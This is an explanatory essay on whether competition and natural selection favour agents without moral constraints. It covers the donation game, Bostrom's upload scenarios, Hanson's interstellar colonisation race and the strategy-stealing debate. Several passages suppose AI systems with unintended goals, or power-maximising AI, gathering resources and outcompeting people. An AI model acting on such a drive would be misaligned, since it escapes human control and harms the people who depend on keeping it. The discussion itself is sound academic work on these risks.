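# Does natural selection favour agents without values, and are moral constraints an evolutionary handicap?

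## What would it mean for morality to be an evolutionary handicap?

Morality would be an evolutionary handicap if it made agents worse at competing for things such as food, mates, customers or, in the case of software, the computers that run it. An agent that refuses to lie, steal or kill has fewer options than one that will do whatever works. If the extra options help, agents without scruples leave more copies of themselves or gather more resources, and after enough rounds of competition most of the remaining agents lack scruples. Charles Darwin recognised this problem for human tribes, and writers on AI have since applied the same reasoning to machines. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, warned that artificial general intelligences (AI systems about as broadly capable as people) that were "not burdened with the constraints of respecting human life and property" might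 defeat those that wish to protect humanity.

Sotala compared the winners to Spiegelman's monsters. These are strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, that the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues grew in test tubes in the 1960s. The original RNA came from a virus and carried genes for infecting cells. Those genes were useless in a tube with a copying enzyme and plenty of raw material, and strands that had lost them took over because they copied faster. On this analogy, a conscience is also useless to an agent and slows it down.

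Human beings evolved and have consciences, so scruples cannot always have been a handicap. But a trait that was an advantage in small bands of hunter-gatherers may not be one among programs that can copy themselves in seconds.

### What natural selection needs

Talk of evolution among AI systems can sound like a metaphor. Whether it is one depends on what natural selection requires, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, traces perhaps the most commonly cited answer to the biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three conditions:

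1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

Genes are not on the list. Heredity here requires only a correlation between parent and offspring, and Lewontin pointed out that a population would evolve whether that correlation came from Mendelian genetics, material outside the cell nucleus or culture. "Any entities in nature" that vary, reproduce and pass on their traits may evolve. A company that builds its next AI model from the last one creates such a correlation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) also models a "Lamarckian" channel, through which an AI system passes on improvements it acquired during its working life, as animals mostly cannot.

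*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) notes that change requires variation, but that the variation must be limited. If offspring differed wildly from their parents, a useful trait or a moral scruple would vanish before it could spread.

According to the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, evolution should be expected wherever Lewontin's conditions hold. Whether they hold for AI is an empirical question. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that they will increasingly hold as AI systems design their own successors, though at first people will decide which systems get computing power, which may make the process more like breeding.

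Fitness here means the rate at which a type leaves copies or gains share in a population, relative to other types. It doesn't measure merit, although the phrase "survival of the fittest", which Fieser (2001), in *Evolution and Ethics*, credits to the philosopher Herbert Spencer, makes it sound as if it does. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use, so that neither takes anything from the other. If one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, then in two hours the fast strain multiplies 64-fold and the slow one 16-fold. A slow strain that began as half the population ends as a fifth of it.

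An evolutionary handicap need not drive the agents that have it to extinction. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, distinguishes two ways for a type of agent to lose out. Its rivals may take its resources until it dies out, or it may keep its numbers while its share of the population and of the world's wealth shrinks. Bostrom considers even the milder outcome a disaster, because the rivals would use up space and matter that could have served something worthwhile.

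Whether a trait is a handicap also depends on the environment. Lewontin describes one of Spiegelman's mutant strands, which resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary strand every 4.1 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute. Resistance was therefore an advantage only when the chemical was present, and whether honesty is an advantage likewise depends on the surroundings.

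### What "values-free" can mean

People who say that competition favours agents "without values" may have quite different agents in mind.

Some people use "agent without values" to mean an agent that has goals but no moral limits on how it reaches them. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that would take over the world to make as many paperclips as possible. It values paperclips, but it values people and promises only for their effect on the number of paperclips.

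Others mean an agent that wants growth and resources for their own sake. In a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such agents "locusts", though by the end he regrets the word and suggests "power maximiser" instead. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, which eventually spends its resources on making paperclips, a power maximiser gathers resources in order to gather more.

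"Values-free" can also describe a system that experiences nothing, not even pleasure or pain. Bostrom imagines a technologically advanced society that contains structures more intricate and intelligent than anything that exists today, but is in a sense uninhabited because there is nobody in it whose welfare matters.

An agent can lack either experience or morality without lacking the other. Carlsmith leaves open whether any intelligent agent that models itself and the world would be conscious. If so, power maximisers would have experiences but no scruples. A program with no inner life could also always refuse to lie.

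No agent is literally without goals, and selection acts on what agents do. For the handicap claim, it is therefore useful to define a values-free optimiser as an agent that pursues its own survival, power or spread with no moral aims and no limits on the means it uses. A power maximiser is the pure case. A paperclip maximiser behaves the same way as long as more power lets it make more paperclips.

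### Aims and constraints

"Morality" also covers two different things, aims and constraints. A moral aim is a good outcome that an agent wants to bring about, such as fewer children dying of malaria. A moral constraint is a limit that an agent keeps to even when breaking it would serve the agent's goals, such as a refusal to lie. An agent can have either without the other. A miser who wants only money may still refuse to cheat customers, and a philanthropist may cheat everyone and give the profits to malaria clinics.

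Competition affects these two very differently. The philanthropist can do everything a merely greedy cheat would do until the money goes to the clinics, while the honest miser passes up profitable deals every year. Carlsmith makes the point with a utilitarian, who judges actions only by the total welfare they produce, competing against a paperclip maximiser. Both can gather resources by the same methods, and they differ only in what they do with them. An agent that will not lie, cheat or steal gives up methods that the paperclip maximiser will use.

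The distinction between aims and constraints is not perfectly clean. If the most competitive strategy involves a lot of suffering or tyranny, an agent with good aims has a reason to avoid it even without a rule against it. But that agent would weigh the harm against the gain, while an agent under a constraint would refuse whatever the gain. The handicap claim is therefore easiest to believe about constraints. It applies to aims mainly where pursuing them uses resources that a rival puts into growth, or where the winning methods are themselves harmful.

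Carlsmith distinguishes two competitive disadvantages of moral AI. The first is that engineers may find it harder to point an AI at goodness than at something they can measure, such as clicks. The second comes from the content of the values, and would remain even if engineers could easily install any values they liked. This section concerns the second, which researchers have begun to study directly. In a companion paper to *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study how selection and learning affect whether AI agents finish a job or keep to a rule when they can't do both.

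### A model of a costly scruple

The simplest model of the problem is the donation game. Two players meet, and each may pay a cost *c* to give the other a benefit *b*. They decide independently. The mathematician Karl Sigmund, in *The Calculus of Selfishness* (2010), sets it up with dollars: a donor pays 5 so that the other player receives 15. Dividing everything by five gives *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, and these payoffs:

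| Payoff to a player who... | if the other gives | if the other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| gives (cooperates) | 2 | −1 |
| keeps (defects) | 3 | 0 |

A player is better off by 1 if it defects, whatever the other player does, because it avoids the loss of 1 that cooperating involves. Yet two defectors get nothing, while two cooperators get 2 each. Game theorists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma. The game can be read as a trade in which each party has promised to ship goods that cost 1 to make and are worth 3 to the other, and no court will enforce the promise. An agent that keeps its word on principle ships the goods, while a values-free optimiser holds on to them.

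According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), Lewontin was the first to apply game theory explicitly to evolutionary biology, in 1961. In the evolutionary version, players inherit their strategies instead of choosing them, and a player's payoff helps determine how many copies it leaves. How the population changes is usually worked out with replicator dynamics, a rule under which a type's share grows when its payoff is above the population average and shrinks when it is below.

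In a large population of half cooperators and half defectors who meet at random, a cooperator averages ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = 0.5 and a defector averages ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5. Cooperators earn less than the population average of 1, so their share shrinks.

How fast it shrinks depends on how much the game matters to the players' lives. The encyclopedia's version of the rule gives everyone a base fitness before any game takes place, adds the payoff to it, and then computes

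new share = old share × own fitness ÷ average fitness.

With a base fitness of 1, cooperators have a fitness of 1.5 against an average of 2, and their share falls from 50% to 37.5%. Repeating the step brings it to about 24%, then 12%, then 3%. The first step takes their share down to 25% if the base fitness is zero, so that fitness comes only from the game, but only to 47.7% if the base fitness is 10. The share falls in every case because a defector's average payoff is exactly 1 higher than a cooperator's in any mixture of the two types.

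The population's average payoff also falls as defectors spread. It is 2 when everyone cooperates, 1 in the half-and-half population, and 0 when only defectors remain. Selection can lower the average in the donation game because a type's fitness depends on how common it is (biologists call this frequency-dependent selection). *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* summarises the fundamental theorem of the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher as a proof that mean fitness rises steadily in the absence of mutation. That result requires each type's fitness to stay fixed, so it does not apply here.

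These results depend on the players being strangers who meet at random, only once, and know nothing of each other's past. Sigmund considers the single meeting artificial, since most people deal mainly with household members, colleagues and others they will see again. Cooperation can spread if players meet repeatedly, have reputations, or tend to meet others of their own type. The model also doesn't distinguish aims from constraints. An agent that wanted the largest total payoff would have a reason to give, since every gift adds 2 to the total, but it might do more good by defecting now, growing rich, and giving later.

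### Darwin's soldier and Darwin's tribe

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin argued that a high standard of morality gives a man little or no advantage over others in his tribe, but gives the tribe an immense advantage over its rivals. Within a tribe, he thought it "extremely doubtful" that the most sympathetic and faithful parents would raise more children than the selfish and treacherous ones. A man who would die rather than betray his companions "would often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature", and men who put themselves at the front in war would be killed more often than the rest. But a tribe with many loyal, courageous and sympathetic members would defeat most other tribes, "and this would be natural selection".

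The donation game shows how both remarks can be true. Suppose 80% of the members of one tribe cooperate and 20% of the members of another do, and everyone meets only members of their own tribe. Cooperators average 1.4 and defectors 2.4 in the first tribe, compared with −0.4 and 0.6 in the second. Defectors do better than cooperators within each tribe, but cooperators in the first tribe do better than defectors in the second.

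Biologists know of cases like this, in which selection at one level opposes selection at another. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle multiplies at the expense of the normal ones inside a cell, so selection among particles favours the mutant. But a mould that carries only abnormal particles dies, so selection among whole moulds favours the normal type, and the two types persist together. The evidence for tribes is weaker. Darwin admitted that it is very hard to judge why one tribe succeeds and another does not, and almost a century later Lewontin found virtually no direct evidence, from experiments or nature, for the many accounts of selection among units other than individuals.

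Darwin argued that fidelity, obedience, courage, patriotism and sympathy among comrades help one tribe to conquer another. Even if he was right, selection of that kind could produce people with strong scruples about how they treat each other and few about how they treat outsiders. An AI system shaped by similar competition might be loyal to its own lineage and ruthless towards everyone else.

This raises the questions of whether scruples lower fitness, and if so for which agents and in what environments, and whether an intelligence with a different history would have scruples at all. According to Fieser, Darwin thought that any animal with social instincts would inevitably acquire a conscience once it became intelligent enough. A machine, or a clever species descended from solitary hunters, might have the intelligence without the social instincts.

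## Why might competition remove every value except the drive to spread?

The donation game is a problem for moral constraints, but a broader argument applies to everything an agent might care about, including harmless things such as music and friendship. An agent could instead use the time, energy or money it spends on them to acquire resources or copy itself. If agents differ in how much they spend this way, their copies inherit the tendency, and there aren't enough resources for everyone, then the agents that spend least take over, and this continues until no such spending is left.

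*The Future of Human Evolution*, by Nick Bostrom, is one of the fullest early statements of this argument. Bostrom disputes the comforting belief that evolution, having led from bacteria to people, will lead to something even better. He describes two futures in which evolution keeps producing intelligence and complexity but eliminates everything that makes them worth having.

### Mindless outsourcers and joyless workers

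Bostrom's scenarios involve "uploads", hypothetical copies of human minds that run as software. An upload can have as many copies as there are computers to run them.

In "The Mindless Outsourcers", engineers learn to split uploaded minds into modules, such as for arithmetic or language, and to connect modules from different minds. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which puts uploads under pressure to standardise. Uploads also start to buy skills they used to have. In a passage that Sotala quotes, an upload asks why it should know arithmetic when it can rent a specialist module to do its accounts. The same goes for finding the right words, and eventually for deciding how to live. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient and lose out to those that outsource it. Each purchase makes sense to the upload that makes it, but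 the end result may be the uninhabited society that Bostrom imagined, a network of modules trading services with nobody conscious among them. Bostrom allowed that bundles of abilities roughly the size of a human mind might be the most efficient kind, but he saw no compelling reason to expect it.

In Bostrom's "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, minds stay conscious but lose humour, love, games, art, dancing and conversation. People enjoy these things because a taste for them helped their ancestors, and Bostrom asked why anyone should be confident that such tastes will keep helping. The fittest worker of the future might do repetitive work without a break and want nothing else.

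The worker might not be miserable. In an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, republished online as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), Bostrom warns readers against imagining how they would feel if they had to work constantly and never saw their families again. Selection might produce workers that love the job or are terrified of doing it badly. But even the happy ones would have lost most of what people now live for.

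Bostrom calls the agents worth preserving "eudaemonic", from the Greek for flourishing. They use some of their resources for things they value for their own sake. Their competitors are values-free optimisers.

### Why today's tastes are weak evidence

Bostrom argues that human preferences are out of evolutionary equilibrium, so the fact that competition produced beings who like music does not show that such preferences would survive further competition. They evolved in an environment that has mostly gone, and selection has not yet adapted them to the present one. The desire for sex used to lead fairly reliably to children, but people with contraceptives can satisfy it and have none. Few men crave donating to sperm banks, although it would be an easy way to leave descendants. Human generations last a few decades, so a mismatch like this can persist for a long time. It might not persist among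 uploads that copy themselves in minutes, because those that wanted as many copies as possible would soon outnumber those that thought one was enough.

Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2025), gives two further reasons to distrust the present as a guide. First, average income is far above subsistence, so societies can afford inefficient habits. Assadi's example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income must eventually stop growing, and a growing population might then bring people back to subsistence. Second, technology now changes so fast that an institution suited to one era rarely has time to displace its rivals before the next. If technology stopped changing, such an institution would have time to displace them.

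The appeal to subsistence comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population outgrows food until misery checks it. The ACOUP history blog post *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* accepts that his conclusion follows from his premises, given unlimited time, but denies that the premises were generally true at any given point in history. This makes it unsafe to assume that a Malthusian future is close. The objection is weaker against the claim that one will arrive eventually, particularly for software, whose population could grow much faster than any human one.

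Some of what people value might survive because it is useful as advertising, though Bostrom doubted that this would save much. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to carry it, and wit or musical skill may likewise show off a good brain. Future agents will still need to impress partners and customers, so perhaps they will still write songs. Extravagant displays are worthwhile when quality is hard to check, but advanced agents may have easier ways to check it, such as running tests or reading each other's code. Plenty of extravagant displays also have no other merit. Burning a pile of money in public proves wealth at least as well as paying for a symphony does, and selection would keep whichever display used the fewest resources to convince people.

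### Losing while growing

Bostrom's milder way of being outcompeted, a shrinking share without extinction, can befall even eudaemonic agents that grow richer every year.

Suppose two types of agent start with equal wealth, and both earn 3% a year on what they own. One reinvests all of its income, while the other spends a third of its income on things it enjoys, so its wealth grows at 2%.

| Years | Slower type has grown | Faster type has grown | Slower type's share |
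|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1-fold | 1-fold | 50% |
| 100 | 7-fold | 19-fold | 27% |
| 200 | 52-fold | 369-fold | 12% |
| 500 | 20,000-fold | 2.6 million-fold | 0.8% |

The slower type grows richer every year. After five centuries it has 20,000 times the wealth it started with, but less than a hundredth of the total. The ratio of its wealth to the faster type's is multiplied by 1.02 ÷ 1.03 each year, so it halves about every 71 years. Any lasting gap in growth rates has the same effect, though a smaller gap takes longer.

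The gap might not last. An agent might close it by growing as fast as possible now and enjoying itself later. Anything that grew 2.6 million-fold on one planet would also run short of some resource. Once nothing is left unclaimed, the slower type's future depends on whether it can keep what it has. If the law protects its property, it keeps a tiny share. If not, the faster type can take that too, and being outgrown ends in extinction. Bostrom concluded that under some conditions only global coordination could prevent such outcomes.

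### The race to the next star

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a case in which nobody protects property and there is always somewhere new to go. "Seeds" travel between "oases" such as stars. A seed that lands at an empty oasis starts a colony, which gathers resources and then launches seeds of its own. Hanson assumes that colonists have varied values, or values that can mutate, and that each colony decides for itself. He also assumes that whoever reaches an unclaimed oasis first owns it, since any other rule seems hard to enforce against travellers moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

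The main result needs only the ratio *N* ÷ *A*, where *N* is the number of seeds a colony launches and *A* is the number that must set out for one to survive the journey. At the very front of the expansion, no rivals occupy the next oasis, so each colony founds *N* ÷ *A* new ones on average.

If *N* ÷ *A* is greater than one, some colony could leave a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and its descendants would still increase in number while moving ahead of everyone else. They would become the new front. This can repeat until there is no spare growth left to trade for speed, so at a stable front *N* ÷ *A* = 1. If only one seed in a thousand survives the trip, the colonists at the front stay just long enough to be able to launch a thousand seeds, then leave.

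A colony that stayed to build a lasting civilisation might be far richer, but its descendants would find the best oases taken. Hanson concludes that selection would leave the front to colonists who mainly value whatever keeps them there. He compares them to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fell behind but kept their ancestors' preferences would hurry to catch up.

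Hanson built his model partly to explain why astronomers see so much unused matter and no aliens, and he lists some of the things it leaves out, including coordination between colonies and slower waves of colonists with different preferences. Ten years later, in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he wrote that which "personalities" prevail will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, raises a different problem. Hanson's colonists make many short hops, so selection acts over many generations. If ships can instead cross very long distances in a single trip, there are few generations between the first launch and the last landing, and the original settlers' values have fewer chances to change.

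### Rats, employers and farmers

Hanson's colonists have new territory to expand into. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the essayist Scott Alexander imagines a population with none. A few rats arrive on an island full of food, where they lounge about and make art. They breed until the island holds ten thousand, the most it can feed, and from then on some of each generation must die. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food. Slightly fewer of its members die each generation, until eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it goes extinct.

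"Moloch" is Alexander's name, taken from an Allen Ginsberg poem, for systems that everyone in them would like to change but nobody can. He thinks these systems share a pattern. Agents competing for one thing get a chance to gain more of it by sacrificing something else. Those who take the chance do well, so the rest must copy them or disappear. In the end, everyone has the same relative position as before, but the thing they sacrificed is gone.

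Alexander's examples mix two processes that affect values differently. His sweatshop owner would like to pay the workers more, but can't without losing customers to cheaper rivals. He still has his values, and a change in the law would let him act on them. In the rat example, the rats that loved art are gone, so none are left who would want things to change.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a post on the blog Nintil, argues that niceness can win if people are only 95% selfish. Because of the difference, this reply works better for the sweatshops than for the island. A little goodwill may well be enough to get sweatshop owners to agree on better wages. On the island, rats that are 95% selfish compete with rats that are 100% selfish, and selection would remove the remaining 5% if it reduced their reproduction at all.

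Alexander named several things that keep competition from quickly removing every value, including spare resources, coordination, and physical limits on what agents can sacrifice. For example, a slave owner who never let his slaves sleep would soon get less work from them. That protection depends on human bodies, and software does not need sleep.

Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen", whether or not that direction is bad. The spread of farming is Assadi's historical example. Farming yields more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farmers could support larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. After thousands of years, nearly everyone lived in a farming society, although early farmers were more malnourished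 and diseased than the foragers they replaced. The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi objects to the word "mistake" because nobody was in a position to choose.

The case is good evidence that competition can spread a way of life that makes people worse off, but not that it removes values in general. Farmers still fell in love, buried their dead and told stories, and they built temples that foragers lacked the resources to build. They gave up health and leisure because larger populations won wars without either. We can't tell from this history whether they would also have given up love if it had reduced harvests, because their children needed parents and love was therefore useful.

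Assadi worries that this sort of limit may not apply to digital minds. They might lose goals that don't help them compete, just as whales lost their feet when feet stopped being useful. If so, a later chance to stop competing and choose a future would come too late, because competition would already have changed what the choosers wanted.

### What the RNA lost and what it kept

The clearest laboratory example of selection removing traits is Spiegelman's RNA, which Sotala uses as a model for an AI without scruples. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) let RNA from the virus Qβ multiply in a tube, moved a small sample to a fresh one, and repeated this 74 times. The timing of the transfers favoured strands that finished copying early, as short ones do.

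By the 74th transfer, the RNA had lost 83% of its length, according to the original paper, which is the better authority on its own experiment. Later accounts give different figures, but in each, most of the molecule was lost. *Viruses and Evolution* reports a fall from 4,217 units to 218 over 74 generations, a loss of 95%. *In vivo, in vitro and in silico* describes a related experiment in which about 3,300 units shrank to 470, a loss of 86%. Chang Liu's review *Protein engineering* (2026) reports that the shortened strand propagated 15 times as fast as its ancestor.

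According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the strand kept the sequence that the copying enzyme recognises, without which it would have left no copies. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* stresses that the RNA did not copy itself, so it could lose even the gene that helps to make the enzyme.

In a later experiment, described in *Structural transition of replicable RNAs during in vitro evolution with Qβ replicase*, the RNA carried the gene for the enzyme's catalytic part and depended on that gene to be copied. Over 32 rounds of copying in microscopic droplets, faster-copying mutants repeatedly took over, as they had in the 1960s. But the main line of descent changed through small mutations, one of which added material, and it kept a working gene.

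Selection in these experiments removed whatever the molecules could do without, which depended on what else was in the tube. So the analogy with a conscience holds only if a conscience doesn't help the agent that has it. If agents need trading partners and get them by being honest, honesty is more like the enzyme gene in the droplets.

### Why no plankton has won

In a keynote, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) objected that nature doesn't fit Alexander's argument. Plankton face about as much competition as anything can, because the ocean surface offers few obvious niches and every cell needs light and nutrients. If competition turned everything into the same optimiser, there should be a single "uber-plankton" by now rather than many species.

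The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson posed this puzzle in 1960 as "the paradox of the plankton", as Nautilus recounts in *Evolution Saves Species From "Kill the Winner" Disasters*. The science writer Saima Sidik describes the top few metres of the ocean as a well-mixed soup in which thousands of species rely on the same nutrients. Theory predicted that the strongest species would exclude the rest, but no species has done so.

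Millidge offers several reasons why no single species takes over. An organism has limited energy, so it can't be the best at everything, and each new species creates openings for others that can eat it or live alongside it. The most important reason is frequency-dependent selection. When one species becomes very common, other species benefit more from specialising in exploiting it, so its advantage shrinks. Nautilus reports modelling in which competition, predation and evolution together push ecosystems towards diversity.

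A small change to the growth example shows how this works. Suppose the faster type starts from a growth rate of 3% and the slower from 2%, and each loses 0.2 percentage points for every 10% of the population it makes up. When the faster type makes up 75% of the population, both grow at 1.5% and the shares stop changing. If the slower type drops to 10%, it grows at 1.8% and the faster type at 1.2%, so the slower type recovers.

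The slower type survives only because the two-point penalty for being common is larger than the one-point gap in growth. If the penalty were half a point, the faster type would still take over. The plankton model that Kenitz, Williams and colleagues describe in *The paradox of the plankton* can also end in either exclusion or lasting diversity.

Millidge's objection refutes the prediction that competition must end with identical agents. It also weakens the growth example, since a slower type need not dwindle forever if faster types attract enough enemies. But the objection doesn't show that anything valuable survives. Millidge concedes that plankton presumably have no values, and their thousands of species all turn light and nutrients into more plankton, each in a different way. An economy of AI agents could be just as varied, with specialists in mining, fraud and fraud detection, and still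 contain no agent that cared about anything except spreading. Hanson's model already allows for this kind of variety, because slower waves of colonists may follow the first and live on what it left behind.

Frequency-dependence would protect a rare kind of swindler just as well as a rare eudaemonic agent. Selection would preserve kindness or a sense of fairness in particular only if these traits benefited the agents that have them. Millidge thinks they do, because they make cooperation possible, but that is a separate argument from the one about plankton. Even if it is right, the agents that cooperate might not be ones whose existence matters. In a reply to Millidge, one reader pointed out that corporations also have reputations and keep agreements, and that a world with only corporations would be dead.

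## Can an agent with values copy the strategy of one without them?

The slower investors in the growth example fell behind because they spent on pleasure every year. If they had invested exactly as their rivals did and put off all pleasure until the competition was over, their values would not have slowed their growth.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave this idea its usual name in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from the mathematics of games. If the second player in noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if playing second, because an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who owns it. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

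The assumption, applied to the future, is that an agent with good values can copy any strategy a rival uses to gain power, and so is at no inherent disadvantage. Suppose AI systems with goals nobody intended control 1% of the world's resources, and people with trustworthy AI systems control the rest. If we divide the people into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the rogue systems, and every group competes as well as those systems do, by symmetry each of the hundred competitors can expect the same share, so people can expect to keep 99% of the future.

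Strategy stealing depends on both players having the same moves available. In noughts and crosses, both may use every square, but a player who refused on principle to take the centre could not steal a strategy that began there.

### Spending on happiness last

In 2012 Carl Shulman applied similar reasoning to Hanson's race between the stars. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to colonise an empty universe at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill it with rich and happy lives, and the "Locusts" want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they too could travel at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and start creating happy lives afterwards.

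The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry extra instructions for pursuing their values. But any probe that builds copies of itself already needs engines, fuel, factory equipment and an AI with an enormous store of knowledge. Shulman guessed that the instructions might enlarge that store by one part in a billion and slow travel by one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind while the Locusts covered 10 billion light-years. Luck with meteorites and the spacing of stars would matter far more. The probes could even carry only an order to obey later messages, which would contain most of the instructions.

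In an endless universe, any lasting speed disadvantage would eventually be decisive, because faster probes would surround slower ones. Shulman answers that the race ends, because the universe is expanding and probes can only ever reach galaxies within a few billion light-years. Early on, destroying a star system to launch slightly faster probes may gain enough extra colonies to make up for the loss, and the Eudaimonians would do it too. But this reason to use up resources for speed fades, since at the last reachable galaxy there is nowhere left to send probes.

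Hanson replied that he agreed this could work for colonists who controlled much of the frontier at the start, but he thought it required a lot of foresight and self-control. Engineers may be able to program enough patience into a probe more easily than they could find it in a person. The patience must also survive billions of years of copying. Shulman expected it to, because computers can correct errors in a file by comparing spare copies, which makes mutation far rarer than in living things.

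The argument depends on when an agent's values reduce its wealth. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth, and both can grow it at 3% a year. In one version, the agent with values gives away a tenth of its wealth at the start and then competes exactly like its rival. In another, it gives up a tenth of a percentage point of growth every year.

| Years | Share after giving away a tenth once | Share after growing at 2.9% instead of 3% |
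|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47.4% | 47.6% |
| 500 | 47.4% | 38.1% |
| 1,000 | 47.4% | 27.5% |

After a century the two policies have led to about the same loss, but only the loss from slower growth keeps increasing. An agent that waits until the end to spend resources on its values does better than under either policy, because it keeps half of the total until the competition is over. The instructions on Shulman's probes do use some resources throughout, but so few that the competition would end before this mattered.

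Some aims can't be postponed. A philanthropist who invests for a century before paying for malaria clinics does nothing for the children those clinics could have saved in the meantime. Christiano accepted in the discussion of his post that people who care less about the long term will have less influence over it, which may give rogue AI systems a one-time advantage. Wei Dai, one of his critics, replied that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the universe's potential value.

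### Strategies that good agents cannot copy

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith listed several ways in which good values might still be a disadvantage, and power maximisers worried him most. Suppose an agent can burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser has a reason to hesitate, because it could have turned the galaxy into paperclips, and so does an agent that wants to fill the galaxy with happy people. A power maximiser has no such reason, because it has no other use for the galaxy. An agent with good aims can copy the burning as long as it gains more than it destroys. Beyond that point, it must either arrive second or arrive first having destroyed more than it gained.

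Carlsmith admits that the example is slightly unfair, because he chose the rival to suit the conclusion. One would expect some possible set of values to have an advantage over one's own. The important question is whether competition would actually produce power maximisers. Carlsmith sees some pressure in that direction, because valuing power for its own sake may be an advantage.

Moral constraints can prevent an agent from copying a strategy. An honest agent, for example, can't copy one that depends on lying. It may benefit from being trusted, but that benefit comes from a different strategy.

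An agent's aims can also stop it from copying the strategy if winning requires exploitation or tyranny, because the harm may outweigh what the agent would gain. The success of liberal societies reassures some people, but Carlsmith pointed out that this record covers about a hundred years and only a few of the possible political systems.

An AI that cares about human beings also has to look after them from the beginning. People need air, food and protection from disease, and an enemy can threaten them instead of the AI. Keeping them alive would take a trivial share of the AI's resources if it owned a thousand star systems, but it takes the largest share at the start, when everyone is competing for the same planet.

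Preventing value drift, a gradual change in what an agent or its successors want, also takes effort. A careful agent tests each successor before handing over power, a step that an agent indifferent to its successors' values can skip. Shulman's error correction preserves the text of an instruction, but it can't ensure that a much more intelligent successor will interpret it the same way.

Carlsmith mentioned only briefly that it may be easier to persuade people to accept some values than others. If an agent can recruit more allies by promising plunder than by promising fairness, one that wants fairness must either accept fewer allies or lie about its plans. But promising fairness could instead attract more allies, and Carlsmith gave no evidence either way.

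Finally, an agent may gain by not reflecting. An agent that never asks whether its plan causes suffering can act sooner than one that stops to check, even if the answer would have horrified it. At 3% growth, an agent that spends ten years reflecting ends up about a quarter poorer than a rival that started at once. The loss happens only once, but it could be much larger if whoever arrives first keeps everything. One reader of the talk gave the launch of the first space probes as an example.

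Wei Dai raised a related problem for people who compete through AI systems that answer to them. People make mistakes, and they may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that defers to its owner's mistaken judgments would then lose to one without an owner. Christiano replied that the AI need not follow its owner's business ideas. It could gather money and other flexible resources, keep the owner in control of them, and put off deciding how to use them. This helps only if the AI can tell what staying in control means when the owner no longer understands the situation.

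### Races that everyone would rather avoid

Carlsmith thinks that *Meditations on Moloch* treats two different problems as one. One is the arms race, in which two countries build huge arsenals because each fears the other, though both would rather have small arsenals and save the money. Hanson's colonists are in the same position if they would all rather travel slowly and waste less. The remedy is an agreement that each side can trust the others to keep. Such agreements are hard to make, but everyone involved wants them to succeed, and Carlsmith hopes that better technology will make them easier.

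A utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser could make an agreement of this kind, since neither wants to burn galaxies for nothing. A power maximiser might refuse, because it likes the race. Carlsmith compares restraint towards such an agent to cooperating with a program that always defects. In the donation game, that means losing 1 each round and getting nothing back.

The contrast is less sharp if the power maximiser wants to own as much as possible and doesn't value racing for its own sake. War destroys property, so the maximiser might accept a border that left it with more than fighting would. But it would have no reason to keep to the border once it expected to win.

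An agent with good values might also be safe without an agreement. One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80% likely that defence is easier than attack in space, and concluded that tolerating power maximisers would lose around 20% of the value of the future. Attackers would need a lot of resources to cross the vast distances in space, so whoever reached a star system first could protect it with a small fraction of its resources. But the reader also thought the most efficient giant structures might be unable to dodge an attack, and gave perhaps a 40% chance that someone could trigger "vacuum decay", a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would destroy everything it reached.

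Another reader complained that the 80% was given with little reasoning, and Carlsmith said in the talk that other people's confidence on the subject surprised him. The estimate also leaves out the race for unclaimed galaxies. Good defences protect the galaxies an agent already holds, but they don't help it reach an empty one before a rival that burns everything for speed. The loss would be near 20% only if Shulman is right that such a rival would be barely faster.

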